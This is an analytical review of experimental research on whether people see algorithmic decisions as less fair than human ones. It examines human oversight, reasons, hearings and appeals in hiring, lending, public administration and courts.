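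In the experiment, the presence of a civil servant affected judgments of integrity. Using fixed rules rather than probabilities had no effect on its own, nor did using public records rather than camera footage. This was surprising because 20 of the 21 owners interviewed had judged integrity by how the system reached its conclusion, and many wanted to know which rule they had broken. Nine also cared where the data came from.

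The gain is harder to divide between ability and integrity. Separate mediation analyses attributed 1.40 points to ability and 1.23 to integrity. These add up to more than twice the total effect of 1.25, so the two estimates must overlap heavily. Participants who thought the decision-maker was competent mostly thought it was principled too. Participants also answered 17 questions about the decision-maker, and explained their answers in writing, before the fairness question. That probably drew their attention to who was deciding and may have enlarged the effect.

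### No gain when a human checks the algorithm

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used a more realistic decision. They told 579 Mechanical Turk workers that the platform was testing an algorithm for awarding its "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The workers submitted their IDs and were told whether they had passed or failed. They learned only at the end that the result was random.

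Some participants read that the algorithm made the final decision, while others read that staff then considered the algorithm's decision "on a case-by-case basis". The staff's involvement raised perceived fairness by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero given the standard error of 0.113. Failing the test lowered perceived fairness by 1.04 points. Participants rated the algorithm 0.40 points less fair if it made more errors for some demographic groups than for others.

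In the loan experiment, the human had even less to do. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 participants about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. The bank's algorithm either decided alone or passed a case to an employee when its confidence was low. The bank could therefore send a rejection that no employee had looked at.

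The employee made no significant difference to perceived procedural fairness (p = .95). A high p-value alone cannot show that an effect is absent, so Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 7.43 times as likely if the employee had no effect as if the employee had one. By convention, this is moderate evidence for no effect.

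In their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version included the employee, and 13 wanted a human to make the final decision in every case. Including the employee seemed to slightly lower ratings of the procedure's consistency and freedom from bias. An employee who steps in only when the software is unsure may look more like a source of unequal treatment than a safeguard.

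### A combination rated below both

*Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Merz, Shollo and Hopf, 2026) describes an online experiment on ethically sensitive decisions with 224 participants. Participants rated procedures that combined a human with AI as less procedurally just than either purely human or purely automated ones. Explanations improved the ratings of all three somewhat but did not make up for the hybrid's lower rating.

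Perceived benevolence largely explained the differences. This conflicts with the holiday-rental experiment, in which a civil servant made the process seem more benevolent and benevolence did not separately predict fairness. Merz and colleagues suggest that people feel uncomfortable when it is unclear who contributes what, which they call "Hybrid Dysphoria". It is speculation, but the combination may have scored below AI alone because people do not expect goodwill from a machine but resent a human who could have shown it and appears to have left the decision to software.

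The sensitivity of the decisions is probably not the whole explanation. Legal decisions are ethically sensitive too, but people rated joint decisions much like human ones in the 264-person experiment that Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) presented at the same conference in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. The result of Merz and colleagues is so far the only one of its kind, so it would be premature to conclude that adding a human usually makes a decision seem less fair.

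### Pooled results from hiring and the workplace

Experiments with a few hundred participants can disagree by chance, which is a reason to combine them. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 365 effect sizes from 73 samples with 24,578 participants. Every study compared reactions to algorithmic and human decisions on matters such as hiring, training and promotion. The detailed results appear in the lead author's doctoral dissertation, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025).

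The effect sizes are correlations (r), which are negative if people react worse to the algorithm. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts into a difference in standard deviations (d) as follows:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

The average effect across all reactions was −.13, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was also −.13 for fairness and −.14 for procedural justice. The largest effect was on interactional justice (how respectfully and openly an organisation treats people), at −.21.

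The meta-analysis does separate automated decisions from those in which the algorithm only supports a human:

| Type of reaction | Algorithm automates | Algorithm supports a human |
|---|---|---|
| All reactions | −.16 | −.04 |
| To the system (fairness, justice, trust) | −.16 | −.04 |
| To the employer (attractiveness, wish to apply) | −.13 | −.16 |

The overall penalty is about 0.32 standard deviations when an algorithm decides alone and 0.08 when it only supports a human. Adding a human therefore recovers about 0.24, or three quarters of the loss. Feelings about the employer are an exception, since they fall by about the same amount whether the algorithm decides or only advises. An applicant might accept an algorithm-advised procedure as fair and still find the company less attractive for using it.

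Moritz reports a statistically significant overall difference between automation and support (p = .030). However, the test has two degrees of freedom, which implies that it compared three categories, and four of the 73 samples fall under neither automation nor support. The p-value is therefore not from a direct test of automation against support. A direct test would probably also be significant, because the difference of .12 is nearly three times its standard error of about .04, estimated from the published confidence intervals.

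The result has two more serious weaknesses. The "support" category includes any system that lets a human intervene, so it mixes algorithm-advised decisions with human-supervised ones, and it is unclear which kind helps. Also, some participants were HR professionals who imagined using the algorithm, not applicants whom it would judge. Reactions were close to neutral when people worked with the system (−.04) and negative when they were subject to its decisions (−.14). If many of the studies of users fall into the support category, the average reaction in that category will be more favorable than applicants' reactions would be.

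The true effects also vary widely across the pooled studies, with a standard deviation of .13, as large as the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, people would react better to the algorithm in about one study in six. Some experiments can therefore be expected to disagree even if none of them contains an error.

### Side-by-side comparison and type of task

The hiring and holiday-rental experiments found gains from adding a human, while the experiments on online work and loans did not. Each participant in all four saw only one arrangement, so direct comparison between advised and automated decisions cannot explain the different results. Such comparison may still make people care more about a human's role, but Moritz found no difference between studies in which people rated one arrangement and studies in which they rated several.

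The main evidence that side-by-side comparison matters comes from *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021), which reports two survey experiments on 109 Dutch public employees. Nagtegaal expected their reactions to depend on the complexity of the management task, but Yurrita and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the results in the holiday-rental paper. They first write that an algorithm-advised human could raise perceived procedural justice for simple tasks, and that for complex tasks employees preferred the combination only if they saw it next to a purely human decision. Later, they group Nagtegaal's work with studies that found no significant difference and mostly had the human supervise. Given this conflict, the experiments should not carry much weight as evidence for either side.

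Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found practically no fairness gap for police searches, so there was little for a human to narrow. But the type of task does not explain the conflicting results well. Lavanchy and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both asked Mechanical Turk workers about selection for work, and only Lavanchy and colleagues found a gain. In the loan experiment, the effect of oversight did not depend on whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. In the meta-analysis, the penalty for algorithms was similar for interviews (−.17), CV screening (−.15) and career development (−.18).

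However, all the tasks in the meta-analysis come from personnel management and may be too similar to reveal a difference. Outside that field, researchers have mostly studied each task with a different design, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task from that of the design.

### Whether the samples were large enough

An experiment can miss a real gain if it has too few participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each of two groups:

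n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Detecting the average gain of 0.24 standard deviations implied by the meta-analysis takes about 278 people per group, or 556 in total. Wang and colleagues had 579 participants. Yurrita and colleagues had only 267 in the loan experiment because they planned to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they tested 11 hypotheses.

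Putting the four experiments on the same scale shows how far they disagree:

| Experiment | What the human does | Gain over automation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Yurrita and colleagues, holiday rentals | Evaluates the output and decides | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Lavanchy and colleagues, hiring | Screens CVs with the algorithm's assistance | 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, online work | Considers the algorithm's decision case by case | 0.06 |
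| Yurrita and colleagues, loans | Checks cases in which the algorithm is unsure | About 0 |

The figure for holiday rentals assumes that fairness ratings had a standard deviation between 1.5 and 2 points. The other figures follow from the published results.

The loan experiment is compatible with a gain of up to about 0.24 standard deviations, so it could have missed an effect of average size. The upper limit for the experiment on online work is about 0.21. Both limits are below the gains in the hiring and holiday-rental experiments. The loan experiment did detect another effect, as participants rated the procedure as clearly fairer if Kim could contest the rejection. Small samples may therefore have hidden a modest benefit, but they do not explain why other researchers found a large one.

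A small sample can't easily explain the loss that Merz and colleagues found either. Small samples usually cause researchers to miss a difference, but they can occasionally produce one in the wrong direction, which is a reason to repeat the experiment.

### Advising versus supervising

The human's role is the best supported of the four explanations. Yurrita and colleagues proposed it after the holiday-rental experiment, in which a civil servant made the decision using information from an AI system. In most earlier comparisons, the human had monitored a system that made the decision. The results in the table fit this pattern, with gains when the human decides and almost none when the human checks the system's decision.

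The pattern is less certain because the experiments also differ in other ways. The loan study concerned a private bank, while the holiday-rental study concerned a city government. Participants in the loan study answered seven questions about the procedure, including whether it was consistent and unbiased, while those in the holiday-rental study answered one question about overall fairness. People may consider a machine consistent even if they would prefer a human to decide, which would make the gain from adding a human look smaller on the seven-question scale.

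Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came closer to a direct test by varying the official's role within one experiment. An official who only sometimes checked, much like a supervisor, raised ratings by about 0.13 standard deviations over full automation, roughly a third as much as an official who analysed every case. On these figures, supervision helps, but too little for the loan experiment to detect. The two roles then differ in degree, which makes the apparent conflict between gains and null results much smaller.

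The experiment on online work is the hardest to explain, especially if a brief look at every case is enough to reassure most people, as it seemed to be in the court experiments. "Case by case" suggests that the platform's staff looked at every worker's result, yet perceived fairness hardly rose. Perhaps participants assumed that staff would seldom change something already called a decision, which would in effect make them supervisors.

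Alternatively, the outcome may have mattered more. Participants in the hiring experiment rated the procedure before any decision about them, while those in the online-work experiment had just passed or failed and those in the loan experiment knew that Kim had been turned down. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of staff involvement separately by outcome and found that, when the algorithm's error rates were equal across groups, it was 0.22 points for workers who passed and −0.20 for workers who failed. The difference between these effects falls just short of statistical significance. If it is real, a human reviewer reassures people mainly while they still expect a good result, and does little for an applicant like Dana who has already been rejected.

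## Why people care who decides

People may want a human to decide about them because a human can catch the software's mistakes, or because they feel more respected when a human decides. These motives correspond to the instrumental and relational accounts of why procedure matters. More accurate software could satisfy people who only want fewer mistakes, but those who want respect would still want a human to decide.

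Studies of fairness ratings have not settled which motive matters more. Expected accuracy explained much of the preference for thorough review by an official but little of the dislike of automated decisions. In the holiday-rental experiment, the effects of ability and integrity overlapped too much to separate. Participants in most of these experiments had to guess how often the software made mistakes. Telling them the error rate, and varying it independently of who decides, is a better test.

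### What job seekers would choose

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) ran this test as a conjoint experiment with 1,919 US job seekers. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair that they would prefer to be evaluated by. In some systems the AI decided alone. In others it screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or it made suggestions to a human who decided. Each system wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and it could offer any of four further features:

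- a meaningful explanation of the decision;
- an opt-out, which lets an applicant ask for a human evaluation from the start;
- an appeal, in which a human reviews the application again after a rejection;
- an independent bias audit.

A feature's effect is the difference between how often people chose systems with it and without it. Job seekers chose 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that did not, so an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points, averaged over all the other features. Because this figure is also an average over people, a few with strong preferences can move it as much as many with mild ones, and it does not show what share of job seekers want an appeal.

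| Change to the system | Effect on its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Bias audit | +0.068 |

The two arrangements with a human had a combined effect of 0.272, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.285 effect of cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds.

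One of the pairs in the experiment shows what these numbers imply. In System A, the AI decides alone, gives no explanation and wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, a human decides after suggestions from the AI and applicants get an explanation, but the system wrongly rejects 30%. Both offer an appeal and an opt-out, and neither has an audit. System B gains from the human and the explanation and loses from the extra errors:

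0.287 + 0.128 − 0.285 = 0.130

If neither system had an advantage, each would attract half of the job seekers. The estimates predict that about 63% would choose System B (0.5 + 0.130), although it wrongly rejects 20 more of every 100 qualified applicants. System B's share would be close to half if it dropped only the explanation, and about 47% if it dropped only the appeal.

This calculation assumes that the effects add up, which works for systems of similar overall quality. It fails at the extremes, because the predicted share for the best possible system against the worst would exceed 100%.

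### Whether an appeal matters more when software errs more

If people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt therefore checked whether the effect of each feature grew as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%.

The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether an effect had stayed about the same, because a statistically insignificant change would not have shown this. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then calculated a 90% confidence interval for the change, which is roughly the range of values compatible with the data. If the whole interval lay between −0.05 and +0.05, they counted the change as negligible.

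The appeal passed easily. Its effect changed by 0.001 between the lowest and the highest error rate, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.022. The opt-out and the audit also passed, with changes of 0.005 and 0.012.

By a rough calculation, the appeal's result is far from what we would expect if job seekers valued it only for correcting errors. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections was worth about 0.014 (0.285 ÷ 20). Suppose job seekers believed that an appeal reverses half of wrongful rejections, and valued a corrected error as much as an avoided one. They would then expect it to help five in 100 qualified applicants at the 10% error rate and 15 in 100 at the 30% rate, so its effect should have risen by about 0.14. Even the top of the interval for that rise, 0.022, fits a reversal rate of only about 8%. An appeal that reversed so few rejections would be worth about 0.02, far less than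 0.156.

The results for the other two features are less informative. An audit checks for unequal treatment of groups, which can occur at any overall error rate, and the descriptions did not include the accuracy of the human who would decide after an opt-out. The limit of 0.05 is also loose for an effect as small as the audit's. That effect was 0.066 at the 10% error rate, so it could have grown by almost half and still passed.

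The human's advantage over the AI alone was 0.285, 0.289 and 0.239 at error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. It changed too much to pass the equivalence test, but if error correction explained the advantage, it should have risen rather than fallen. The fall may not be real, since it was no longer significant when the researchers analysed the choices with a different standard model.

Job seekers also valued a human who could not have corrected most wrongful rejections. When the AI screens first, the human sees only the applicants who pass. The others get an automated decision and can reach a person only by appealing or opting out. Yet this arrangement kept about 90% of the advantage of having a human decide on every application (0.257 against 0.287), and the gap did not grow with the error rate. Some job seekers may not have noticed that the human would never see the rejected applications. If so,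 the words "human decides" made the system more attractive than the human's role justified.

Onlookers also tend to prefer human decision-makers. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 people compare judges, bank managers and algorithms that decided on pretrial release or loans. Each decision-maker's profile stated how often released defendants committed crimes or borrowers defaulted, and how often white and minority people were wrongly jailed or refused loans. With these figures held constant, people still preferred humans on average, though individuals differed a lot.

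Equal treatment of groups mattered little to people in that experiment, just as the bias audit mattered little to job seekers. In the pretrial cases, people valued closing a 20-point gap between the error rates for white and minority defendants about as much as lowering both rates by three points. Both results suggest that people care less about how a system treats groups than about what it may do to an individual.

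### What the job seekers' choices leave open

The experiment is evidence against the view that people want procedures only as protection against a system's average error rate. It does not show that they want respect instead, because, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt note, concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern.

The results are also consistent with some versions of the error-correction view. Job seekers may expect appeals to work less well in a bad system. If they thought that appeals reverse 60% of wrongful rejections when the error rate is 10%, but only 20% when it is 30%, they would expect appeals to help six in 100 qualified applicants in both cases and would value them equally. Participants read that a human would review the application again, but not how often such reviews succeed. Some may also have taken the offer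 of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. Repeating the experiment with a stated success rate for appeals would test both possibilities.

A third version concerns the individual case. Dana can't tell from an average error rate of 10% how likely the software is to misjudge her. If she has an unusual career, she may expect a human to understand it better, whatever the average error rate. She would be worried about accuracy, but her choices would look as if she valued the human for some other reason.

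The choices were also hypothetical. Participants did not have to prepare an appeal or wait for one, and they could not turn down both systems. Real applicants may accept procedures they dislike. On five-point scales, the job seekers' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that these employers have the right to do so averaged 2.85.

### Being reduced to a number

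In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) proposed that people expect an algorithm judging them to consider only what numbers can express, and so to miss the context that gives those numbers meaning.

In their first experiment, 199 online workers read about a company that was promoting or laying off half of its staff. They rated the fairness of the process at 4.92 out of 7 when managers chose the employees and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They believed the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0) and gave as much weight as the managers to measurable ones such as hours worked. But they expected it to give less weight to leadership, attitude and potential, which helped explain the fairness gap.

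That expectation isn't the whole explanation, because people still consider an algorithm less fair when they are told that it takes such qualities into account. The researchers tested this with 1,654 employees of a private university, who read about a new process for deciding on promotions, layoffs and pay. Either an HR team or an algorithm ran the process, using either qualities such as leadership or measures such as hours worked. Employees rated the process 0.28 points fairer if it used personal qualities and 0.17 points fairer if the HR team ran it. Each preference held regardless of the other feature, so people also dislike it when humans reduce them to numbers. Both effects were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

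Another experiment, with 213 students, suggests why describing the algorithm's criteria may not help. The students prepared for a video interview that they thought could lead to job opportunities. Some learned that the evaluator would weigh the content of their answers and their body language equally. This detail made a human evaluator seem fairer, but not an algorithmic one. Newman and colleagues concluded that people doubt whether an algorithm can use the right information even when it has it.

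These findings seem to favour accuracy over respect as the explanation. The researchers likewise argue that people find algorithms unfair mainly because they expect algorithms to use incomplete information. In most of the experiments, though, the participants had no strong tie to the organisation, so they had little reason to look to it for recognition of their standing.

But the questions did not clearly separate concern about accuracy from concern about respect. In an experiment on performance reviews, 197 students rated how far the process "would just reduce me to a number" and whether information about their performance would be lost, and the researchers averaged these answers into one score. A student could agree with the first statement because the number would be wrong, or because being treated as a number is insulting even if the number is right. Newman and colleagues expect that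 an employee who loses a promotion because nobody considered all the facts will also feel disrespected.

The same ambiguity appears in the interviews that made the complaint well known. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed 19 people in a British city 15 fictional decisions by computer systems, all unfavourable to the person concerned, on matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance. The participant quoted in the title then objected that the system ignored the man's "actual ability", which is a complaint about missing information. Others objected to the treatment itself. One called an automated refusal of a promotion impersonal, and another missed any "sense of negotiation". Some saw no moral problem, reasoning that a computer only does what people tell it to.

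The interviews show that both complaints exist, but not how common they are or whether a human who gave the same refusals would have drawn fewer complaints. Binns and colleagues also ran two online experiments with 390 participants in total, but did not measure respectful treatment in them. In early trials, people had found questions about it hard to apply to a computer.

Some workplace evidence suggests that feeling dehumanised matters in its own right. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* reports that algorithmic evaluation was related to job satisfaction mainly through employees' sense that the organisation dehumanised them, and less through workload. The data are correlational, so dissatisfied employees may simply describe both their employer and its software more harshly.

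If people mainly fear that an algorithm will miss something, perceived fairness should depend on how much a human can add. Newman and colleagues tested this with 189 online workers who read about a company's annual bonuses. In two versions, an algorithm set the bonuses, either alone or with the HR team able to adjust its figures by up to 10%. In the other two, the HR team set the bonuses, either alone or with the option of considering an algorithm's recommendation. Participants rated the versions led by the HR team about half a standard deviation fairer than those led by the algorithm.

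This supports the earlier conclusion that advised decisions seem fairer than supervised ones. Newman and colleagues go further and say that people saw the adjustable algorithm much like the one that decided alone. But with about 47 people per version, the experiment would probably have missed a true difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so the right to adjust may have helped a little.

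### Being considered as an individual

A decision can use plenty of information and still ignore what is particular about a person. In the subtitle of *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) name respectful treatment and individualized consideration as two separate things it lacks. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite that work when they raise the concern that automated evaluation cannot weigh an applicant's circumstances. They suggest that this concern and the wish for standing may both contribute to the value people place on a human decision-maker. The concern about individual circumstances also explained part of the fairness gap in the hiring experiments by Lavanchy and colleagues.

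MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes the broadest evidence on individual consideration, a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues. They combined 163 studies covering over 82,000 reactions to AI and humans in 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task needed a personal approach. People preferred AI only if it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not need to be personal. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud or sorting large amounts of data, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

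People would therefore not want an algorithm to interview them just because it performed better. But the meta-analysis compares different kinds of decision, and interviews differ from fraud detection in much more than the need for a personal approach. People may also want individual consideration for reasons other than respect. Lu told MIT that people want a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from others. Patients might want this because it makes them feel valued, or because they expect a better diagnosis from a doctor who knows their history.

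### Human and mechanical tasks

The idea that the task determines how people react goes back to an influential experiment from 2016. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, divided management tasks into those that seem to need mechanical skills, such as processing data, and those that seem to need human skills, such as judgment and emotional understanding. She gave 228 online workers a short story about an employee or applicant and said that either a manager or an algorithm had made the decision. They rated its fairness from 1 to 7:

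| Task | Manager | Algorithm | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 0.31 |
| Scheduling café shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 |
| Selecting job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 1.58 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

Only the gaps for selecting applicants and evaluating staff were statistically significant. Lee had expected the opposite for these tasks, because judgments about people leave more room for bias and an algorithm has no favourites. A few participants mentioned this advantage, but most thought that an algorithm lacked the intuition to recognise a good candidate or could not interpret a tone of voice. Others found the process demeaning, and one wrote that the applicant would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine".

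The difference may arise because people accept instructions from software more readily than judgments of their worth, rather than because some tasks are human and others mechanical. The algorithm told the factory worker and the barista what to do, but it evaluated the applicant and the call-centre employee. Each version also had only about 28 participants, too few to establish that people see managers and algorithms as equally fair for mechanical tasks.

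*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) separates making a moral decision from checking that others keep to moral standards. It reports that 302 participants were more willing to have AI do the checking than make the decision, by about a third of a standard deviation. They seemed to think that AI had no ulterior motives and so would be less tempted to relax the rules. When AI had to make the decision, more of them objected that every moral situation is unique. People may therefore value an algorithm's indifference to individuals when they want a standard enforced, but object to it when they want their own case considered.

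Lee expected people to change their views about which tasks need a human as algorithms improved. They might stop caring whether a person or software assessed job applicants once both did it equally well. But she also thought people might still find it demeaning to be assessed by software, however well it performed. A meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) of two decades of experiments with consumers found a modest average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations, and describes it as changing quickly and depending strongly on context. In a hiring experiment ten years after Lee's, the preference for a human remained even when job seekers read that the system wrongly rejected only one in ten qualified applicants. Lee asked people to rate how someone else was treated, while the later experiment asked them to choose how they would be treated themselves, so comparing the two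 cannot show whether the preference has weakened.

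## Reasons, hearings and appeals in automated decisions

An organisation that automates a decision can still explain it, hear the person before making it, or let them appeal afterwards. These steps can give people some of what they seem to want from a human decision-maker. Explanations and appeals both made hiring systems more attractive to the job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, though a human decision-maker mattered more than either.

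Courts and public agencies already offer reasons, hearings and appeals for human decisions. Offering them for automated decisions therefore narrows the gap in perceived fairness only if they help automated decisions more, or if the human decisions lack them. In a large German experiment, reasons about the individual case helped automated decisions more than human ones, but a smaller experiment on hiring reported a benefit whether a human or an algorithm decided. Hearings have helped both kinds of decision about equally.

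### Five versions of a rejection letter

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed rejection letters to 4,250 people who matched the German adult population in age, gender and education. Each participant read three cases in which a public body rejected an application. An asylum seeker in Cologne asks to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lives. A mother wants a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of her home. A graduate in business psychology applies for a master's programme in psychology.

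Some participants saw letters signed by an official named Meyer, and others saw letters with a notice that the decision was fully automated. Neither group learned anything else about who decided, so participants could not tell whether Meyer had studied the file carefully or just signed a text drafted by software.

The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In shortened form, the graduate's letter had these five versions:

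| Reasons | Letter to the graduate |
|---|---|
| None | We cannot offer you a place on the master's programme. |
| Empty | The rejection, plus: we decided under the applicable regulations. |
| Abstract rule | The rejection, plus: applicants need a final grade within the limit of 2.10 and a relevant degree as the regulations define it. |
| Causal | The abstract rule, plus: you have 8 credits in physiological and biological psychology, which is fewer than we require. |
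| Counterfactual | The abstract rule, plus: with 10 credits in that subject instead of 8, you would have got a place. |

Causal reasons give the facts that led to the result, and counterfactual reasons describe a change that would have led to a different one. Henning and Langenbach call a statement that the decision followed the regulations a placebo, because public bodies have to follow them anyway and the statement explains nothing about the case.

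### How much individual reasons helped

Participants rated the fairness of the decision and the appropriateness of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7. These are the averages of the two ratings across all three applications:

| Reasons | Human | Automated | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Empty | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| Abstract rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Counterfactual | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.21 |
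| Causal | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

(An appendix to the paper has the automated figures for causal and counterfactual reasons the other way round, which does not fit the gaps and regressions in its results section.)

Compared with no reasons, causal reasons raised the rating of automated decisions by 1.22 points and that of human decisions by 0.82. Counterfactual reasons raised them by 1.10 and 0.74. The 1.22-point gain is close to a standard deviation, far more than most procedures in the earlier experiments achieved. The automated decision with causal reasons scored 0.65 points higher than Meyer's decision without reasons, and about a quarter of a point higher than Meyer's decision with an empty or abstract reason. An agency that automates its decisions and explains each one could therefore seem fairer than an agency whose officials make the decisions but send form letters.

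When the human and the algorithm both explained the individual case, the human kept a small advantage on average. It was largest for daycare places, at 0.26 points with causal reasons and 0.36 with counterfactual ones. For the other two applications, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and Henning and Langenbach describe it as effectively closed. That description fits university admission, where the gap with causal reasons was only 0.06 points, better than the refugee's transfer, where it was 0.18. Judging from the published p-value, the transfer gap could have been as large as 0.43, close to the gap of about half a point without reasons.

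Individual reasons may help an algorithm more than a human official because people doubt that the algorithm has looked at the case. A letter that mentions the graduate's 8 credits is evidence that the software considered her record, but participants probably already assumed that Meyer had read the file. The experiment did not measure this doubt, but Henning and Langenbach did rule out the simpler explanation that the human ratings were already too high to rise much further, since few were near the top of the scale.

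Abstract rules raised ratings less reliably. When a human decided the admission case, they raised ratings less than the empty sentence did. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule was too long. Its content may also have been a problem. Participants knew that the graduate's final grade was 1.90, which met the only requirement the letter stated clearly (lower grades are better in Germany), and the letter did not mention the requirement she had failed.

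Counterfactual reasons are popular with computer scientists partly because they can tell people what to change, but the ratings do not suggest that participants valued them for this. The asylum seeker's letter said that he could have moved if his wife or child, rather than his sister, had lived in Hamburg. He cannot act on this, yet the version had the highest average rating of the five. Its lead over the causal version was not significant. The mother's letter was more practical. It said that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. Participants rated it clearly below the causal version, which said that the centres she had chosen were full. Perhaps it seemed to blame her for wanting a place near home.

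In all three cases, a rule led directly to the result. Henning and Langenbach leave open whether reasons would work as well for decisions that require discretion or rest on statistical correlations. A hiring model may combine hundreds of details from a CV, so there may be no single reason for a rejection, such as a missing credit. Several counterfactuals can also be true of the same rejection, and someone has to choose which one to send.

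Reasons also helped in a smaller experiment on hiring. *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with 921 participants and found that explanations raised ratings of the outcome, the process and the way the employer treated applicants, and made people more willing to recommend the employer. These effects held whether an AI system or a human had made the decision.

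The two experiments differ on whether giving reasons narrows the fairness gap between automated and human decisions. Malin and colleagues report a benefit whether a human or AI decides, but no larger benefit for AI. If the benefits were equal, an employer could make automated rejections seem fairer by explaining them, but a recruiter who gave the same explanation would still seem fairer by the same amount. The difference between the findings may be due to sample size. If Malin and colleagues' 921 participants were divided equally among four versions, their experiment would have about a 40% chance of missing an extra benefit as large as the one Henning and Langenbach found. People may also expect more from a recruiter than from an office that allocates daycare places, so it is too early to assume that the German daycare result applies to hiring.

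### A hearing before an algorithm

It is less obvious that a hearing could make an algorithm's decision seem fairer. Part of the value of speaking to a judge is being heard, and people may not feel heard by a computer that transcribes their speech. The robot-court experiments by Chen and colleagues tested this with a story in which a man named John Smith always loses his case. In the first experiment, with 1,710 US participants, he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drug charge or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants.

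The decision came from a human or an algorithm, both described as highly accurate. In some versions John had a hearing. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that this let the algorithm evaluate his credibility and emotions. The decision could also be interpretable, meaning anyone could follow it through a flowchart and work out how much each factor counted.

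| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an interpretable decision together raised perceived fairness by 0.582 points on a seven-point scale, almost exactly the amount by which using an algorithm lowered it. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". People would rate an AI judge that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

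That comparison matters because human courts decide many matters on paper and do not always explain their decisions well. But the gap does not close if the human judge offers the same procedures. A hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.355 points and the algorithm's by 0.226. The two increases do not differ significantly, and there is no sign that hearings help algorithms more.

Participants' beliefs suggest why. In the second experiment, doubts about whether John had a chance to put his case explained only 2% of the algorithm's lower rating. Doubts about its accuracy explained 29%, doubts about its thoroughness 27%, and doubts about whether it understood his perspective 12%. These shares depend on strong assumptions that Chen and colleagues could not test. If they are roughly right, a hearing does not address people's main objections to the algorithm. An individual reason does address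 doubts about thoroughness, which would help explain why reasons narrowed the gap in the German experiment but hearings did not in the American one.

John never received an explanation, even when the decision was interpretable. Participants learned only that someone could reconstruct how the decision was made. This may have reassured them about the system in general without giving them any evidence that it had considered John's own circumstances.

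The value of the hearing itself is uncertain for two reasons. Participants who read that John had no hearing also read that other people sometimes get one, so part of the effect may be resentment that he was excluded. The story also guaranteed that the algorithm could use what John told it. Without that guarantee, a defendant who spoke into a microphone and received the standard decision a second later might reasonably conclude that the hearing was a sham.

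### Appeals and who should review them

Appeals usually bring in a human reviewer, but only after the automated decision has taken effect and only for people who ask. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, the right to contest a rejection made the procedure seem fairer, while checks by an employee did not. People may care more about a review they can start themselves than about one the bank starts when its software's prediction is uncertain.

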